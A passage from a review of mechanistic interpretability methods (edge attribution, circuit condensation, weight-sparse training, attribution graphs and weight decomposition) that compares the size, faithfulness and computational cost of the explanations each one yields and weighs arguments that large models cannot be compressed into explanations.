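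Conmy and colleagues' search tests edges one at a time, which takes so many runs that Senthil Kumar could use it for only 8 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. Newer methods score all the edges at once. They estimate the effect of removing each edge by multiplying the change in the value it carries by the output's sensitivity to that value. EAP-IG, a refinement, averages the sensitivity over several points between the edge's original value and its value after removal, because the sensitivity can vary between them. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges. On a small test graph, these scores had a correlation of 0.545 with the measured effects of removing each edge.

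Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that existing methods ignore position in the prompt, although an attention head may matter at only one word. Across four behaviours and eight models, EAP-IG's subnetworks were about 13 times smaller than those found by removing edges in random order. They were still large, with a median of 416 edges and a minimum of 68 in the 19 runs that Senthil Kumar examined closely. Proving by brute force that a 400-edge subnetwork contains no smaller faithful one would require testing 2^400 subsets.

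### Retraining a model around one behaviour

Senthil Kumar's method, Circuit Condensation, changes the model so that a smaller subnetwork is enough to produce the behaviour being explained. Each round scores the remaining edges and proposes cutting the lowest-scoring 30%. It then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, until the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's output. The method accepts a cut only if accuracy on that behaviour stays within five percentage points of the full model's and predictions of other text get at most 5% worse by a standard measure. Otherwise it restores the previous state and tries a smaller cut.

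The condensed subnetworks had between 3 and 1,976 edges. They were smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of the 32 combinations, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 in the best run. The average was about 18 for indirect object identification and for copying repeated words, but only 5.1 for making verbs agree with their subjects and 2.7 for completing Python documentation. When Senthil Kumar ran the same search without retraining, the subnetworks were 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

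Nineteen of the condensed subnetworks had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset. Eleven of them contained no smaller faithful subset. In the worst case the method kept 12 edges where 3 would have been enough, an approximation ratio of 4.

A condensed subnetwork explains the retrained model, so it matters how closely that model resembles the original. The two models gave the same answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and most of the subnetwork's edges were ones that EAP-IG had ranked highly in the original. But the retraining seems to have simplified the mechanism. An earlier manual study of GPT-2 had identified 26 heads involved in indirect object identification, including eight backups that mainly take over when others fail. Condensation kept 17 of the 26 and dropped three of the backups. The manual study's explanation also fits the condensed subnetwork better than it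 fits the original GPT-2. When Senthil Kumar altered one internal variable as that explanation prescribes, the answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed subnetwork, but in only 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two models share an explanation without first stating that explanation. It defines two explanations as equivalent if all the networks that could implement them are equivalent, and gives an algorithm for estimating this equivalence in transformers. Such a test might show whether retraining had changed a model's mechanism, but someone would still have to find the explanation.

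Condensation takes more computation than searching a fixed model. Each proposed cut needs up to 500 training steps, and a typical run checks about 32 candidate states. The process starts again for each behaviour. It also worsened predictions on a separate body of text by a median of 9%.

### Paying for the explanation during training

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, simplified the network during training. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

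Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they ran a second optimisation to find the fewest nodes (neurons and other individual channels) that could perform it while every other node was held at its average value. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given task loss, the subnetworks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

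The subnetwork for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and every edge is a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another subnetwork determines whether the model closes one list or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head responds if the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a very long nested list for a flat one, because extra text dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues confirmed the prediction in the full model, and lengthening the list also caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the pruning score, because the inputs that tested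 the prediction played no part in finding the explanation. The pruning score is a fairly weak test because it holds deleted nodes at their averages, which is less demanding than giving them values from other inputs. Early experiments suggested that the stricter test would be much harder for the subnetworks to pass.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect a large one to remain because chips multiply solid blocks of numbers far more efficiently than scattered ones. Pruning requires further computation, with 256 runs for each combination of model and task. People then spent about a day on each of three subnetworks, which were chosen because they looked simple. ARC hopes to explain a network with about as much computation as it takes to train it,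 and this method needs at least 100 times that much.

The extra computation seems to make the weights easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Applying the method to existing dense models is harder. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark's type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to study a narrow but important behaviour of a large model, such as deception, because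 explaining everything the model does would take too much computation.

### Attribution graphs from a replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, left the original model unchanged and trained a more readable substitute for its multilayer perceptrons. The substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of millions of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature takes the model's internal vector at one layer as input and helps reproduce the perceptrons' outputs at that layer and all later ones. The model with the transcoder in place of its perceptrons is called the replacement model.

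A 10-million-feature replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

To study a particular prompt, researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly. Because the error nodes force this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. They can then draw an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Pruning removes the least influential parts of the graph, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

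A smaller graph leaves more of the computation to the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from known sources instead of error nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, graphs of 236, 55 and 27 nodes scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58, respectively.

Attribution graphs can correctly predict the effects of interventions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Predictions are less reliable many layers after an intervention. One layer after, the changes in the replacement model and the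 original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the examples are a biased sample of successes. Some failures come from holding attention fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph shows the model copying "Sally" but not why it attended to the earlier name. Others come from unusual inputs. When a request for malware was disguised with odd capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognised the request.

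Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take 6.9 × 10^21 operations, or 3,844 hours on one H100 chip, and that the 2-billion-parameter version would take 210 hours. Google trained the larger model on about 8 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 4 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The transcoder would therefore add less than 2% to the computation used in training. This looks encouraging for the idea that explaining a model can take no more computation than training it, although the transcoder is only a partial substitute for the model and people still have to interpret each graph. Free software has made the method more widely available, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

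### Breaking up the weights

A transcoder may imitate a network's outputs using a different computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing up the network's own weights. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, each specified by two lists of numbers. It trains them so that the network needs as few as possible at each token. The training also aims to make the unneeded ones removable in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage.

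They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside its embedding table. The result has 9,972 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. Given the dimensions of the matrices, those 205 contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1–3% of the 28 million weights. All 9,972 contain between 15 and 38 million, so the full description is about as large as the network. Its advantage is that a reader needs only a small part of it at a time.

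Keeping only the subcomponents that the method marks as important makes the model's predictions about as good as they were after 8–12% of its training. If random portions of the other subcomponents are kept too, the figure rises to 27%. The only comparable published figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. An adversary that searches for a damaging combination of subcomponents to remove can do much more harm. The divergence from the original model's predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but these results show that a faithfulness score can depend heavily on how long the adversary searches.

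Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests that the subcomponents reflect real structure in the network. Transcoders, by contrast, tend to split broad features into narrower ones when given room for more features.

### Comparing the measurements

| Method | Scope of one explanation | Size | Faithfulness | Computation |
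|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG search (Senthil Kumar) | One behaviour | Median of 416 edges in 19 runs | Same accuracy as the condensed subnetworks | Gradient calculations, no retraining |
| Condensation (Senthil Kumar) | One behaviour | 3–1,976 edges | Accuracy within 5 points of the full model | Up to 500 training steps per proposed cut |
| Sparse training (Gao and colleagues) | One task | 9 edges for closing strings | About 86% probability on the right answer | 100–1,000 times normal training, plus 256 pruning runs per task |
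| Attribution graph (Ameisen and colleagues) | One output on one prompt | Often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges | Replacement matches the next token on 50% of harder prompts | Estimated 210–3,844 chip-hours for a transcoder |
| Weight decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Whole network except embeddings | 9,972 subcomponents, about 205 per token | As good as after 8–27% of training | Fitting at least 60 million numbers to 28 million weights |

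Only the first two rows are directly comparable, because they use the same graphs, prompts and test of accuracy. An edge in a sparse model is one weight, while an edge in Senthil Kumar's graphs joins whole components, and a single attention head in GPT-2 has about 200,000 weights. A subnetwork with three such edges can therefore leave most of the calculation unexplained.

The faithfulness scores differ just as much. Guessing gets half the answers right in a two-way choice but almost none when the model picks the next token from tens of thousands. Resource requirements are also hard to compare, because a transcoder can be reused for every later prompt, while condensation must be repeated for each behaviour. Only Gao and colleagues quantify the human labour of interpretation, which may be the largest requirement.

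### The argument that large models do not compress

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that the whole project is mistaken. They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such an explanation existed, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller and more efficient, and that any summary that short would leave out rare cases, where the dangers often lie.

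Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the field's record is poor. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later detected harmful requests less effectively than a simple baseline. They would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules.

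*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, suggests that an advanced AI system may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of predicting its behaviour is quicker than running it in its real environment. According to the post, coarse models of the system might still make reliable predictions.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that no paragraph could explain everything in a large model, since the facts it has memorised already take up far more space. But a person doesn't need to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite premise, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, and this could be true even if the explanations were extremely long. A person could then look up the part that bears on a particular decision. Attribution graphs and weight decomposition are supposed to work this way.

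A short program can take a very long time to run, so the argument about efficiency is wrong to equate a short description with a fast computation. Gao and colleagues' sparse models have much smaller subnetworks for each task than dense models do, yet they take at least 100 times as much computation. Large models are trained to predict well for a given amount of computation, so an efficient model could have a much shorter description that would be slower to run.

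The objection about rare cases is stronger. The attribution graph failed on the disguised malware request, which is the kind of input that matters for safety. The explanation of bracket counting did reveal a rare failure that the original task had not shown, but that was in a small model trained only on code. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

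### Chosen tasks and the hardness theorems

Adolfi and colleagues' theorems concern the worst case, so none of these successes contradicts them. A heuristic can work well on four behaviours in eight models and fail on others. It can also return a useful subnetwork that is not the smallest, as condensation did in 8 of the 19 cases that Senthil Kumar could check. The check was a brute-force search, which takes twice as long with each extra edge.

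Sparse training and condensation also avoid the theorems, but by changing the network until the search becomes easier. This is reasonable for developers who are willing to use the changed network, but anyone who has to explain an existing model still faces the original search problem.

The failures are not evidence that the theorems apply, either. An attribution graph might give no insight because the transcoder is too small, the method leaves out attention, or the behaviour has no short explanation. None of these would show that a short explanation exists but takes too much computation to find.

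Success on chosen tasks is also weak evidence of how much of a model researchers could explain. They pick behaviours with clear right answers and prompts that are easy to generate in pairs, and many uses of language models have neither. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for a quarter of their prompts, which is the closest thing here to an estimate of coverage, but the figure is informal and they chose the prompts themselves.

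Explaining many behaviours one at a time would also be slow. If a model had 100,000 behaviours and each took one day to explain, a researcher working 250 days a year would need 400 years. AI systems could do much of this work faster, but separate explanations may not add up to an explanation of the whole model, because the same components take part in many behaviours and other subnetworks may explain a behaviour equally faithfully. The effects of removing edges do not always add up within a single behaviour either. Senthil Kumar removed pairs of edges from 48 condensed subnetworks, and every subnetwork had at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects.
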